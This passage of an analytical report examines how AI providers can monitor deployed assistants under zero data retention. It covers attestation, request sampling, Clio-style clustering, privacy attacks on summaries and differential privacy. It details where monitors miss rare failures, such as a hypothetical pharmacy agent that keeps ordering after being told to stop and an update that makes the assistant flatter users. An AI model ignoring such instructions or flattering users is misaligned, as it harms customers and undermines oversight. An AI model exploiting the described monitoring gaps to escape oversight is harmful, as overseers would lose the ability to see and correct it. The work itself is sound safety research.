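Customers who control the encryption keys usually still have to trust the provider to handle the decrypted text properly. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* describes one such arrangement, for some business workspaces. OpenAI's systems generate a data key to encrypt the customer's content. They send that data key to the customer's key service, which encrypts it with a master key that OpenAI never sees, and then they store the encrypted data key. To read the content, OpenAI's systems must send the key service a request to decrypt the data key. The customer can refuse, and its key service can record each request. But once the data key has been decrypted, OpenAI's computers can read the text.

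A trusted execution environment is meant to remove most of that remaining trust. The processor encrypts the memory that belongs to a protected area and refuses to let other programs read it, including the operating system and an administrator with full control of the machine. The text becomes readable only inside that area. Remote attestation then gives the customer evidence about what is running there:

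1. When the manufacturer makes the processor, it builds in a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When software loads into the protected area, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters one character of the program.
3. The customer's computer sends a random number. The processor signs a statement containing that number, the fingerprint and a new public key whose private half exists only inside the protected area.
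4. The customer's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. The random number shows that the statement is fresh and not a copy of an old one.
5. If everything matches, the customer's computer encrypts the text, or the key to its stored records, so that only the software in the protected area can read it.

A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), notes on a Google research post, Google addressed this by publishing the processing code for a system that analyzes how people use AI features, and it treats reproducible builds as a precondition for attestation. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published code gets the same program, and therefore the same fingerprint.

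If the provider published the whole monitoring system, an attacker could practice against a copy of the classifier. The provider could instead publish only the code that surrounds the classifier and controls what leaves the protected area. Outsiders could then confirm that nothing leaves except an alert giving, say, one of 20 categories and one of 4 severities, whatever the classifier does inside. An alert with only 80 possible values can't carry a transcript. A category such as "asks about pregnancy" could still reveal something private, so outsiders would also need to see the list of categories.

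Attestation can't show that the classifier works well, since a useless classifier also has a valid fingerprint. It also can't show that every request passes through the protected area. If the pharmacy's telephone line bypassed the monitor, every attestation from the website would still be valid. The customer must also trust the processor's maker. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* says users must still trust outside network operators and abuse monitoring systems too, and argues that such clouds don't give true guarantees the way end-to-end encryption does.

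Updates are also difficult, because each new version of the monitor has a new fingerprint and someone has to decide whether to accept it. The customer will delay improvements to the classifier if it examines every version, but if it accepts them automatically, it is trusting the provider again. Tetali's talk abstract, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Tetali leads the team at OpenAI that builds this kind of infrastructure.

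OpenAI is applying the technique to the model itself under the name Private Inference. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and replies stay encrypted inside "attested confidential environments" while the model works on them. OpenAI began testing it with a small group of customers on November 25 and has given no date for general release. Anthropic's EFS, as announced, relies on older tools: customer storage, customer keys, access policies and audit logs. With those, the pharmacy chain could check when Anthropic's systems opened its records, but not what the software did with the text afterwards.

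### Finding the agent that kept ordering

Private Safety Processing is the more promising of the two for failure C because OpenAI's announcement gives that failure as an example. Whether it would catch the pharmacy's agent depends on which exchanges are stored.

Suppose the task takes five requests. The first contains the customer's instruction to stop, and each of the other four places an order. If the system stores a random 1% of requests (an invented rate), the chance that it stores at least two of the five is

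1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. Even that is too generous, because two stored orders look as routine together as they do apart. A reviewer needs the instruction and at least one of the orders. The chance of having both is 0.01 × (1 − 0.99⁴), about 1 in 2,500. If the agent ignores 20 customers a day, storage will contain a usable pair about once every four months. For an even chance of catching any particular case, the system would have to store more than half of all requests.

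Sampling whole tasks works far better. If the software picks 1% of tasks and stores every request in them, it uses about the same amount of storage and captures 1 case in 100, or one every five days. The only change is that the software selects by task number instead of by individual request. OpenAI's terms refer to "a sample of requests" without specifying how the company draws it.

With sampling by request, detection depends almost entirely on which exchanges a classifier flags for storage. A classifier trained to spot suspicious content will flag none of the five exchanges, because each looks harmless. A classifier trained to flag instructions to stop, and to make the software keep the rest of that task, would capture 18 of the day's 20 cases at 90% recall. The extra storage would be modest, because customers say stop in only 1 task in 100.

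A system that stores all traffic, as EFS appears to within its window, avoids this problem because all five requests are available to compare. The chain's 1,000,000 exchanges a day, at perhaps 4 kilobytes each, come to 120 gigabytes a month, which would fit on a laptop. The automated review might still not recognize an ignored instruction, since the signals that Anthropic lists for EFS concern weapons and stolen credentials, not cases like an unneeded box of blood-pressure tablets.

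### Leaving the investigation to the customer

An alert's usefulness depends on the person who follows it up. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that the alert queue "is now yours to staff". If the pharmacy's monitor flagged 1 exchange in 2,000 and each took five minutes to review, the chain would need about five people working full time. Unlike a large bank, a chain of six shops doesn't already employ such people.

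For many failures, though, the customer's staff are the better judges. A pharmacist will recognize a tenfold overdose faster than a safety reviewer at an AI company, and already has permission to see medical information. Banks asked to hold the records themselves. One endorsement Anthropic published, evidently from Wells Fargo, reads "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

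The customer's incentives are more worrying than its competence. A pharmacy chain that finds its assistant has been giving wrong doses faces lawsuits and bad publicity. Except where incident-reporting laws apply, it may fix the problem quietly or stop investigating. OpenAI would still have the category and severity of any alert its own systems raised, but it wouldn't know about a fault that only the chain's pharmacists had noticed.

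The provider also has trouble repairing a model from a category alone. An engineer who reads "Agent exceeded its authority, medium severity" can't tell whether the model misread the instruction, lost it when the software trimmed the conversation, or disregarded it. Each cause needs a different repair, and the chain would have to make the second. OpenAI says customers may share the text, and that they might do so to appeal, to clarify legitimate activity, or to support an investigation into verified abuse. All three reasons concern whether somebody misused the service. A customer reporting that the model itself went wrong needs a channel designed for that, and could send a version of the text with the names and medical details changed.

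The customer can compensate for the emphasis on misuse by running its own checks on the stored text. Under ZDR, the wrong-dose classifier in failure A produced about 1,090 flags a day, and nobody could tell which were real errors. With records, a pharmacist could read a hundred of them and expect to find about eight real errors. If a user complained about a failure nobody had foreseen, the chain could search the past month for others like it. These checks may well be more useful to the chain than the provider's alerts. They require nothing from the provider, so a chain that stored its own traffic could have run them all along.

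Under either system, the pharmacy chain in the example would have to start keeping transcripts, which would break its promise to its own customers. Zero retention would then describe only what the AI company holds, while the chain kept what a customer typed about a rash on file for weeks. The chain would need to tell customers this plainly, and some of them would stop asking such questions.

People other than safety reviewers also seek stored records. In the New York Times copyright suit, a court made OpenAI produce 20 million user chats, according to the LessWrong post. If the pharmacy holds the records, a court can demand them from the pharmacy. Gogia says of Private Safety Processing that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation without removing it, and the legal exposure seems to shift in the same way.

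An organization can hold records and still miss the failures in them. Anthropic had stored the contractor chats that its biological-weapons classifiers never checked, but the gap in checking lasted eleven months.

A pharmacy chain would start with less expertise than Anthropic and with alerts designed for other dangers, but it can at least test whether those alerts work. A tester can tell the agent to stop, have a script place an order under the same task number, and see whether anyone at the chain is alerted.

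## Summarising usage without people reading conversations

Even a pharmacy chain that stores its own conversations can't have people read a million a day, and many customers would object if it tried. A language model can read them instead and give staff only a short description and a count for each group of similar conversations. Anthropic built the best-documented system of this kind. It published the design in 2024 as Clio and has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

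### From conversations to groups

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out the steps. Applied to the pharmacy's stored conversations, they would go as follows.

1. **Facets.** A facet is one question that the system answers about every conversation. Ordinary code answers some of them (how many messages were there?), and a small, cheap language model answers the rest (what did the customer ask for?). The instructions tell the model to leave out names, places and other identifying details and to use at most two sentences. A parent's long message about a feverish four-year-old becomes "The user asked how much paracetamol syrup to give a young child."
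2. **Embedding.** Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Clustering.** An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k provisional centers, assigns every embedding to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle.
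4. **Description.** A larger model reads 50 randomly chosen answers from a cluster, plus 50 similar answers from outside it for contrast. It then writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description.
5. **Minimum sizes.** The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
6. **Privacy audit.** A model scores each remaining description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the software deletes those that score below 3.

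The system also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories and work down to the lowest level, which can have thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps the value of k secret because people who run coordinated accounts could use it to work out how much they could do without forming a cluster of their own.

The pharmacy could afford to process a full day's traffic for about $490, based on Tamkin and colleagues' estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices.

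### What the 2024 tests covered

To test the pipeline, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 categories, and checked whether the pipeline assigned each one to the right category. It did so for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it was right for 84%. People also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

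To test privacy, the team used a model to check for private information at each stage of a run over 5,000 conversations. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The model was right 98% of the time on a separate set of 1,237 examples with known answers.

Most of these accuracy figures concern topics. The closest thing to a test of judgment compared Claude's and human reviewers' rankings of how harmful each conversation was, and they agreed well (a correlation of 0.84). Nobody tested whether a model could tell that an assistant's answer was wrong.

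Anthropic's safety staff found abuse with the system. One large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic came from a network of automated accounts. No individual conversation broke the rules, so a classifier applied to one conversation at a time would have had nothing to flag. Staff also found accounts reselling access to Claude.

The system also exposed errors in Anthropic's existing classifiers. For each cluster, the team compared the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged with Claude's rating of how concerning they were. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the mismatches showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

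The pharmacy's provider could use this comparison to find out whether a rise in wrong-dose flags comes from a worse assistant or from flu season. If nearly all the extra flags fall in a cluster about cold remedies, flu season is the more likely explanation.

However, the abuse discoveries came from a version of Clio with much weaker privacy protection. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this version separately from the one used for research. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. The research version keeps its protections, which make it acceptable to users but remove much of what the safety staff relied on.

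### Three outside groups try it

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pilot in which research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own facets. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the details, including how much staff withheld when they reviewed the clusters before sharing them.

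| Group | Source of conversations | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai, the chat app | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code, a programming agent | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most evidence of misuse and held back descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. It also told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. Anthropic has a conflict of interest in deciding what outsiders may see of its own product, but the shares it withheld or changed are small.

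The more serious gap is that the pilot used only conversations from individual users and left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. An assistant like the pharmacy's would run through the API, so the pilot provides no evidence about it. Leaving out API customers was a choice rather than a technical limit, since Anthropic (2026) published aggregate figures on API use in its June Economic Index report.

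The Stanford group's *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in examining the assistant's conduct. It looked for friction, meaning anything that slowed a user's progress, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. The model was the source in 38.6% of the conversations with friction, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted (28.5% of conversations with friction) or made something up (8.3%). In another 42.0%, an unclear request and the model's misreading of it made each other worse. By these figures, fabrication was the main source of friction in about 4% of all conversations.

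That is useful to know, but friction is a poor guide to the pharmacy's failures. A customer who believes a wrong dose experiences no friction, and flattery probably reduces friction. Oxford's early results are consistent with this. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed, so an assistant that had stopped contradicting people would appear to have improved. METR's early results are about how much time coding agents save, which has little bearing on misbehavior.

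The pilot also showed how hard it is to word a facet well. For each facet, Shao and colleagues labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared their labels with Claude's. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the group reworded the questions until agreement reached 100%. Perfect agreement on ten conversations is still compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, and the true rate may be even higher because the group tuned the questions on those same conversations.

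Anthropic found that some questions that worked on WildChat, where use is more casual and creative, produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because it suspected a badly phrased prompt had spoiled the results.

### Looking for flattery

This method should be well suited to detecting Failure B, the update that makes the assistant flatter its users, because the update affects so many conversations. But Anthropic gave its research partners a list of warnings about interpreting clusters, and nearly all of them apply here.

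If the provider writes the facet "How did the assistant flatter the user?", the reading model will describe flattery in every conversation, including those with none, because the question assumes there was some. The provider would then find flattery in 100% of conversations both before and after the update. Anthropic advises including an option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations before clustering them.

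Labels also tend to overstate problems. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favor names that clearly describe harm, which helps staff notice real harms but makes ordinary behavior look worse. Anthropic gives the example of agreement with a user, which may be labeled "uncritical sycophancy". At the pharmacy, a cluster with that name might be full of conversations in which the assistant correctly agreed with customers that ibuprofen is best taken with food.

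The size of a cluster also does not measure how common a behavior is. Small differences in the wording of the model's summaries can split one behavior across several clusters, and two runs over the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster per facet, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If the cluster "praised the user's decision" grew from 4,000 conversations in March to 9,000 in April, the increase might only reflect a change in where k-means placed the cluster's boundary.

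The accuracy figures from 2024 are for facets about topics. Tamkin and colleagues did not validate facets in which Claude judges a model's behavior, and Anthropic explicitly says that nobody should cite the published figures to support clusters based on those facets.

The provider should count flattering replies with a fixed label, correct the count for the classifier's errors as usual, and use clusters to learn what the flattery is about. If the count shows that flattery has tripled, a cluster named "Supported customers' plans to stop blood-pressure tablets" shows which part of the problem to fix first.

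Narrow factual questions would also help. "Did the customer mention stopping a treatment?" and "Did the assistant suggest asking a doctor or pharmacist?" leave the reading model less room for interpretation than "Was the assistant sycophantic?" If the assistant suggested a doctor in 80% of such conversations before the update and 45% afterwards, the provider would have a strong reason to withdraw the update.

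Facets can sometimes be checked against records from outside the conversation. METR compared Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks would take with known completion times from an earlier study, and found that the two correlated. The pharmacy could likewise check "the assistant placed an order" against its order system, but there is no such record of whether a customer deserved a compliment.

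### Private details in the summaries

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave the clusters to a team at Imperial College London to test whether they could identify users, with two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. The team identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description included distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially in future studies. Larger minimums will hide more of the rare behavior that a safety team would want to see.

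The Imperial team worked only from the finished results. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a stronger attacker who also plants conversations in the data before the analysis. The researchers built a local copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 public conversations with invented medical chats mixed in. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

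When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker could confidently name a disease for 17% of the patients and was right every time. Guessing from the known facts alone would have been right for only about 24% of those patients. Alibaba's Qwen models were the most vulnerable. With them, the attacker named a disease for 65% of patients and was right for 98% of those patients.

The privacy audit detected none of this. In a further experiment where the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 cluster descriptions revealed the disease. The auditing model rated none of them a violation and gave more than half the best possible score, on the grounds that they contained no names or addresses. Yet an age, a gender and a few symptoms can be enough to identify one person.

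The attack succeeded much less often as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of patients among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. It was also less reliable against Urania, a similar system with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical. It publishes a sample's dates only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to act. Each study covers only a random sample of Claude's traffic, so most planted conversations would be left out, and the rest would have to fall into the right cluster without being noticed by software or staff. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors reportedly already send very large numbers of conversations.

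Anthropic's argument seems stronger for studies like the pilot, because sampling protects the target directly. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, then 999 out of 1,000 possible targets are not in it, whatever the attacker does. The argument seems weaker for routine monitoring of a single deployment. A pharmacy chain that analyzed all its traffic every night would create the conditions under which the attack worked best: a predictable schedule, no sampling and, if the chain were small, a small dataset.

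Summaries can also leak private details without an attacker if the model writing them quotes the conversations. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. None appeared after Mehta dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. This result is less impressive because the deletion rules included patterns written to match the planted strings.

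Mehta's figures for how much the protection removes are more useful. It cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 removed clusters made up two-fifths of the topics but contained only about 7% of the planted strings, which suggests that they held few conversations. An unusual failure is more likely to be in a small cluster than a large one.

### Can it run under zero retention?

Clio reads stored conversations, and Anthropic excludes customers with zero-retention agreements from it. A chain that holds its own records could run the whole pipeline itself, since Tamkin and colleagues published most of the prompts and the other parts are standard software. If nobody holds records, a model would have to answer Clio's questions about each exchange while it was still in memory. The server would then delete the exchange and keep the answers to cluster later.

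Whether a provider can store summaries and still claim zero retention depends on whether a summary counts as part of the conversation or as information derived from it. Read literally, a promise not to store prompts and replies does not rule out storing a sentence that describes them. Providers already keep some derived information, such as the classifier results that Anthropic retains under ZDR, and a provider could present a summary as a slightly longer label.

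An answer chosen from eight options carries at most three bits of information, too little to describe anyone, but a two-sentence summary has room for an age, a gender and a disease. When Annamalai and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku summarize their medical chats under Clio's instructions, the disease remained in 49% of the summaries, the patient's gender in 53% and the age in 22%. The instructions do not mention diseases, which are hard to leave out of a summary of a medical question.

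Keeping only the embeddings would not solve the problem, because they are designed to preserve meaning. Each embedding also takes up about 3 kilobytes at four bytes per number, nearly as much as a typical exchange.

Free-text summaries are best treated as retained content. A hospital that bought zero retention to keep diagnoses off other companies' disks would not accept one-line summaries of its cases being stored there. Answers from a short fixed list are closer to classifier labels, as long as nobody can link a long series of them to one person. Customers who care about this distinction should have it written into the contract.

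A provider could do part of the clustering without keeping any summaries, because k-means needs only the centers. When an exchange arrives, the software computes its embedding x, finds the nearest center c, adds one to that cluster's count n, and moves the center slightly:

new c = c + (x − c) / n

It then deletes x. After thousands of exchanges, the center is an average that reveals very little about any one of them. The provider could watch the counts and notice if more exchanges than usual were far from every center.

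Describing the clusters is the difficult part, because the describing model has to read about 50 summaries together. If the pharmacy's 1,000,000 daily exchanges fell evenly into 1,000 clusters, 50 summaries for one cluster would take about 70 minutes to arrive. The server would have to hold them for that long, perhaps in a trusted execution environment that released only the finished description. To enforce a minimum number of accounts, it would also have to store which accounts it had counted. Keeping data for about an hour inside protected hardware is a modest exception to zero retention, but customers should know about it.

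Working in memory also makes failure C invisible again, because each summary describes a single request. With stored records of whole tasks, a facet could record whether the agent kept acting after the customer told it to stop. The 20 cases a day would then exceed a minimum of 25 within two days.

### Why a wrong dose stays hidden

Suppose a chain of six shops handles 3,000 exchanges a day and its assistant gives wrong doses at the usual rate of 1 in 10,000. About nine customers a month would receive a wrong dose. If the minimum cluster size is 25, as in Mehta's experiment, staff would never see those nine cases, even if the system grouped them perfectly.

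With a minimum cluster size of m and a failure rate of p, it takes about m / p exchanges for a failure to become visible. Here that is 25 / 0.0001 = 250,000 exchanges, or 83 days of the small chain's traffic. The output might not even show that a cluster is missing. Anthropic merges clusters that are too small, so the nine cases could end up inside a larger group called "Answered questions about common medicines".

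Grouping is unlikely to separate right and wrong answers perfectly. If the facet is the customer's request, a reply giving the wrong dose of paracetamol is grouped with thousands of correct replies, because the customers all asked the same thing. Even if the facet describes the reply, right and wrong answers would probably both be summarised as "gave dosing advice".

The error is also unlikely to reach the describing model. If one of 10,000 exchanges in a cluster about children's painkillers contains a wrong dose, the chance that the 50 randomly chosen answers include it is 1 in 200. Even if they did, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the answers, not just one or two. The national chain would therefore probably also miss its 100 wrong doses a day, although 100 is well above the minimum.

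A yes-or-no facet about a known failure can detect much rarer cases than open-ended clustering can. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes using Anthropic Insights to analyse 250,000 conversations. About 0.01% of US conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% included a request that broke the company's election rules. In this sample, those rates amount to at most 25 and 5 conversations, respectively. An open-ended cluster of five conversations would fall below almost any minimum cluster size.

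The first of those rates happens to equal the pharmacy's rate of wrong doses, but the comparison makes the method look more reliable than it would be for the pharmacy. Requests for voting advice are easy to recognize, so false positives may be very rare. Wrong doses are much harder to recognize, so false positives could easily outnumber the real cases.

### Failures that nobody has named

Open-ended clusters are still the best chance of seeing failure D, because they are the only part of the system that doesn't need categories chosen in advance. Anthropic's staff found the network of automated accounts when they had no classifier for coordinated search-engine spam. In October 2024, Anthropic also ran Clio on conversations in which a new model operated a computer, because it assumed its earlier testing had missed some of the risks.

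The open-ended facets in the 2024 paper were about what the user wanted, and the reading model was instructed to avoid mentioning the chatbot. That suits a search for misuse, but if the assistant does something strange in response to an ordinary question, a summary of the question won't show it. The pharmacy would need a facet such as "What, if anything, did the assistant do that the customer had not asked for?", with "nothing" as an acceptable answer.

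Comparing this month's clusters with last month's would produce many false discoveries, because the cluster boundaries change with every run. It is better to cluster old and new conversations together. Suppose a random half of the pharmacy's customers have an updated assistant. The provider can pool equal numbers of conversations from the two halves, cluster them once, and look for clusters that come mainly from the updated half.

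A cluster of 100 conversations should contain about 50 from each half, give or take 5. Even with 1,000 such clusters per run, chance would produce one with 70 or more from the updated half in only about one run in 25. The provider can apply this test without knowing what to look for. The test still needs enough affected conversations to form a cluster, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

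The method also depends on the reading model being able to recognise the fault. Anthropic's system uses Claude to read the conversations, and the assistant in them is usually Claude too. If both have learned the same false claim about a drug, the summary will describe an answer that repeats it as helpful. A model from a different company would be less likely to share the error, but using one would mean sending customers' medical questions to that company.

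Finally, someone has to review the results. Stanford's 17 facets produced 891 clusters, and Tamkin and colleagues advise treating any cluster as a lead to investigate further. Anthropic's safety staff can do that by opening the conversations. Under zero retention, the pharmacy's provider would have only the cluster's name, a count and a two-sentence description that might exaggerate the problem. It would have to reproduce the behavior to find out whether the problem was real.

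## Differential privacy and the detection of rare harms

Clio protects users with rules of thumb, such as minimum cluster sizes and a model that audits the descriptions, but Annamalai and colleagues extracted patients' diseases despite all of them. Simple totals can also reveal private information. Suppose the pharmacy chain publishes hourly counts for each town of customers who asked about HIV medicines. A neighbor who knows that only one person in a small town used the assistant between two and three o'clock can learn from the table whether that person asked about them.

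Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an organization publishes. The organization meets this limit by adding random noise to its figures. A rare failure can still be detectable if the noise is added in the right place and someone has listed the failure in advance. Otherwise the noise usually hides it.

### What the definition limits

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a certain person's data and the other doesn't. Let M be the procedure, partly random, that turns a dataset into published figures. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

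Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality has to hold in both directions. It means that whatever the organization publishes, it would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing without that person's data. The number ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which the two probabilities can differ, which is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. If a neighbor thinks there is a 1% chance that Maria's exchange was among those flagged, seeing the published count at ε = 1 can raise that to at most 2.7%.

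Many systems use a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. Roughly, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails outright, so organizations set it very low, for example at one in a hundred million.

The same inequality limits what a safety team can detect. Suppose the team wants an alarm that goes off on only 1% of the days when nothing is wrong. If one customer is seriously harmed, the chance that the alarm goes off is at most 2.7% at ε = 1, however it is designed. For k affected customers the limit is e^(kε) × 1%, which is 7% for two customers, 20% for three and 55% for four. For five or more, it exceeds 100%, so the inequality no longer restricts detection. A differentially private statistic at this setting therefore can't reliably reveal a single death, but it may reveal several.

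### Noise added to the total

The standard way to publish a count is the Laplace mechanism. Adding or removing one person changes the number of affected customers by at most 1. The provider computes the exact number and adds a random amount x, drawn with the probability density

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|).

This curve peaks at zero and falls equally on both sides. If the exact count were 101 instead of 100, the distribution of the published count would shift by 1, and the density at any published value would change by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1.

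In failure A, the assistant gives a wrong dose to 100 of the day's 1,000,000 users. With a perfect classifier, the published figure would be within 5 of the true one on more than 99% of days, so the 100 cases would stand out.

With a realistic classifier, the noise matters even less. The classifier that wrongly flags 1 harmless exchange in 1,000 produces about 1,090 flags a day, and chance alone moves that total by about 33. Adding noise of 1.4 raises the 33 to 33.03, so formal privacy makes a single daily total practically no less useful to the safety team.

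The drawback is that someone has to hold the exact count until the noise is added. Under zero retention, the server could keep the count in memory and update it just before deleting each exchange. Anyone who could read the count before and after Maria's exchange would know whether the classifier had flagged it. Customers have to trust the provider not to look, or rely on a trusted execution environment to stop it from looking.

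### Noise added on each device

Noise added on the customer's phone removes the need for that trust, because the provider only ever receives scrambled answers. In the simplest method, randomized response, each phone holds one bit: 1 if the exchange contained a wrong dose and 0 if it didn't. The phone sends the true bit with probability p and the opposite bit with probability 1 − p. For the message to meet the limit, p can be at most e^ε times 1 − p, so

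p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is 0.731 at ε = 1. More than a quarter of the phones send the wrong answer.

The provider can correct for this on average. If T of n customers received a wrong dose, the expected number of 1s is T × p + (n − T) × (1 − p). Writing Y for the number of 1s that arrive, the estimate is

T = (Y − n(1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

Each phone's answer has a variance of p(1 − p), so Y has a standard deviation of √(n × p × (1 − p)). Dividing by 2p − 1 gives the error in the estimate:

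√(1,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269) / 0.462 ≈ 443 / 0.462 ≈ 960.

If the assistant made no mistakes, about 268,941 phones would send a 1. With 100 wrong doses, about 268,987 would. The provider would have to detect that difference of 46 in a total with a standard deviation of 443. A harm would have to affect roughly 2,900 customers a day, or 1 in 350, to raise the total by three standard deviations.

The table compares the two methods for one day at ε = 1, assuming perfect classifiers.

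| Failure | True cases | Error with central noise | Error with on-device noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses, national chain | 100 | 1.4 | 960 |
| Wrong doses, six-shop chain | 0.3 | 1.4 | 53 |
| Flattery after the update, national chain | 300,000 | 1.4 | 960 |

Adding noise on each device still allows detection of failure B, the flattery, which rises from 100,000 to 300,000 cases a day, but not of wrong doses at either chain.

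Some methods come close to the accuracy of central differential privacy without requiring users to trust one server. Each phone can add a little noise to its answer and encrypt it so that the server can decrypt only the sum, which then contains about as much noise as a central server would have added. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that encryption isn't enough by itself, because an operator could group one real phone with fake ones and subtract the fake phones' known answers from the sum. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a design that combines encrypted sums with trusted execution environments so that Google can obtain only anonymized totals.

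### Daily releases over a month

A safety team wants a new figure every day, and every release weakens the privacy guarantee. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) gives the basic composition rule: two analyses of the same data, each with a limit of ε, have a combined limit of 2ε. If each daily figure has an ε of 1, a customer who uses the pharmacy's assistant every day for a month has a total ε of 30, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about ten trillion. More careful accounting gives a somewhat smaller total, but it still grows with every release.

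If the provider wants to limit the month's total privacy loss to 1, it can allow only 1/30 each day. The central noise then has a standard deviation of about 42. With a perfect classifier, the 100 wrong doses would still be visible, because averaging over the month would reduce the error to about 8. On-device noise at the same daily setting gives an error of about 30,000.

Here central noise starts to make harm harder to detect. With the realistic classifier, chance variation of 33 and noise of 42 combine to a standard deviation of about 54. A doubling of wrong doses adds 90 flags, which is 2.7 standard deviations without the noise but 1.7 with it. The provider could instead publish one monthly total with noise of 1.4, but it might then learn of a dangerous update four weeks late.

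All of this depends on the unit of data that the guarantee protects. If the guarantee covers single conversations, each conversation appears in only one daily release and its ε stays at 1 all month. A customer with 30 conversations is no better protected, however, so a promise of "ε = 1" means little unless the provider also states the unit.

To protect all of a user's data, the provider must add enough noise to a total to hide the largest contribution any one user could make, so it has to cap each user's contribution. According to Cheu and colleagues, setting the cap too low loses real signal, while setting it too high adds needless noise. Their system chooses caps automatically, using a private estimate of the 83rd percentile of users' contributions.

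That choice suits popular topics better than harms concentrated among a few people. In failure C, the agent might place 40 unwanted orders for one customer and a single unwanted order for another. With a cap of 1, each customer counts once, so the provider learns how many customers the agent ignored but not how many unwanted orders it placed for each.

### Categories that nobody listed

When the provider has a fixed list of categories, it can publish a noisy count for each one, including those with no cases. A category that a model creates while reading conversations is more dangerous to publish, because its presence alone reveals that someone's conversation contained it. If one customer asks about taking lithium during a pregnancy she has told nobody about, and the model turns that into a label, publishing the label exposes her whatever the count.

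The provider therefore has to hide any category that contains only one person, with near certainty. It publishes a new category only if the noisy count is above a threshold τ. A category with one person in it passes if the noise is greater than τ − 1, which happens with probability ½ × e^(−ε(τ − 1)). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

τ = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε.

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the threshold is about 19 users. A category needs about 23 users to have a 99% chance of appearing. At ε = 0.1, the threshold rises to about 178 users.

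These figures assume that each person adds to only one category. If the model gives every exchange five labels, each label gets a fifth of both ε and δ, and the threshold at ε = 1 rises to about 98.

Nobody has thought of failure D, so it can only appear as an unlisted category. Suppose it affects 1 in 10,000 of the national chain's customers, or 100 people a day. That is enough for the category to be reported if the reading model describes every case the same way. If the model uses ten different phrases for ten people each, none of the phrases will be reported.

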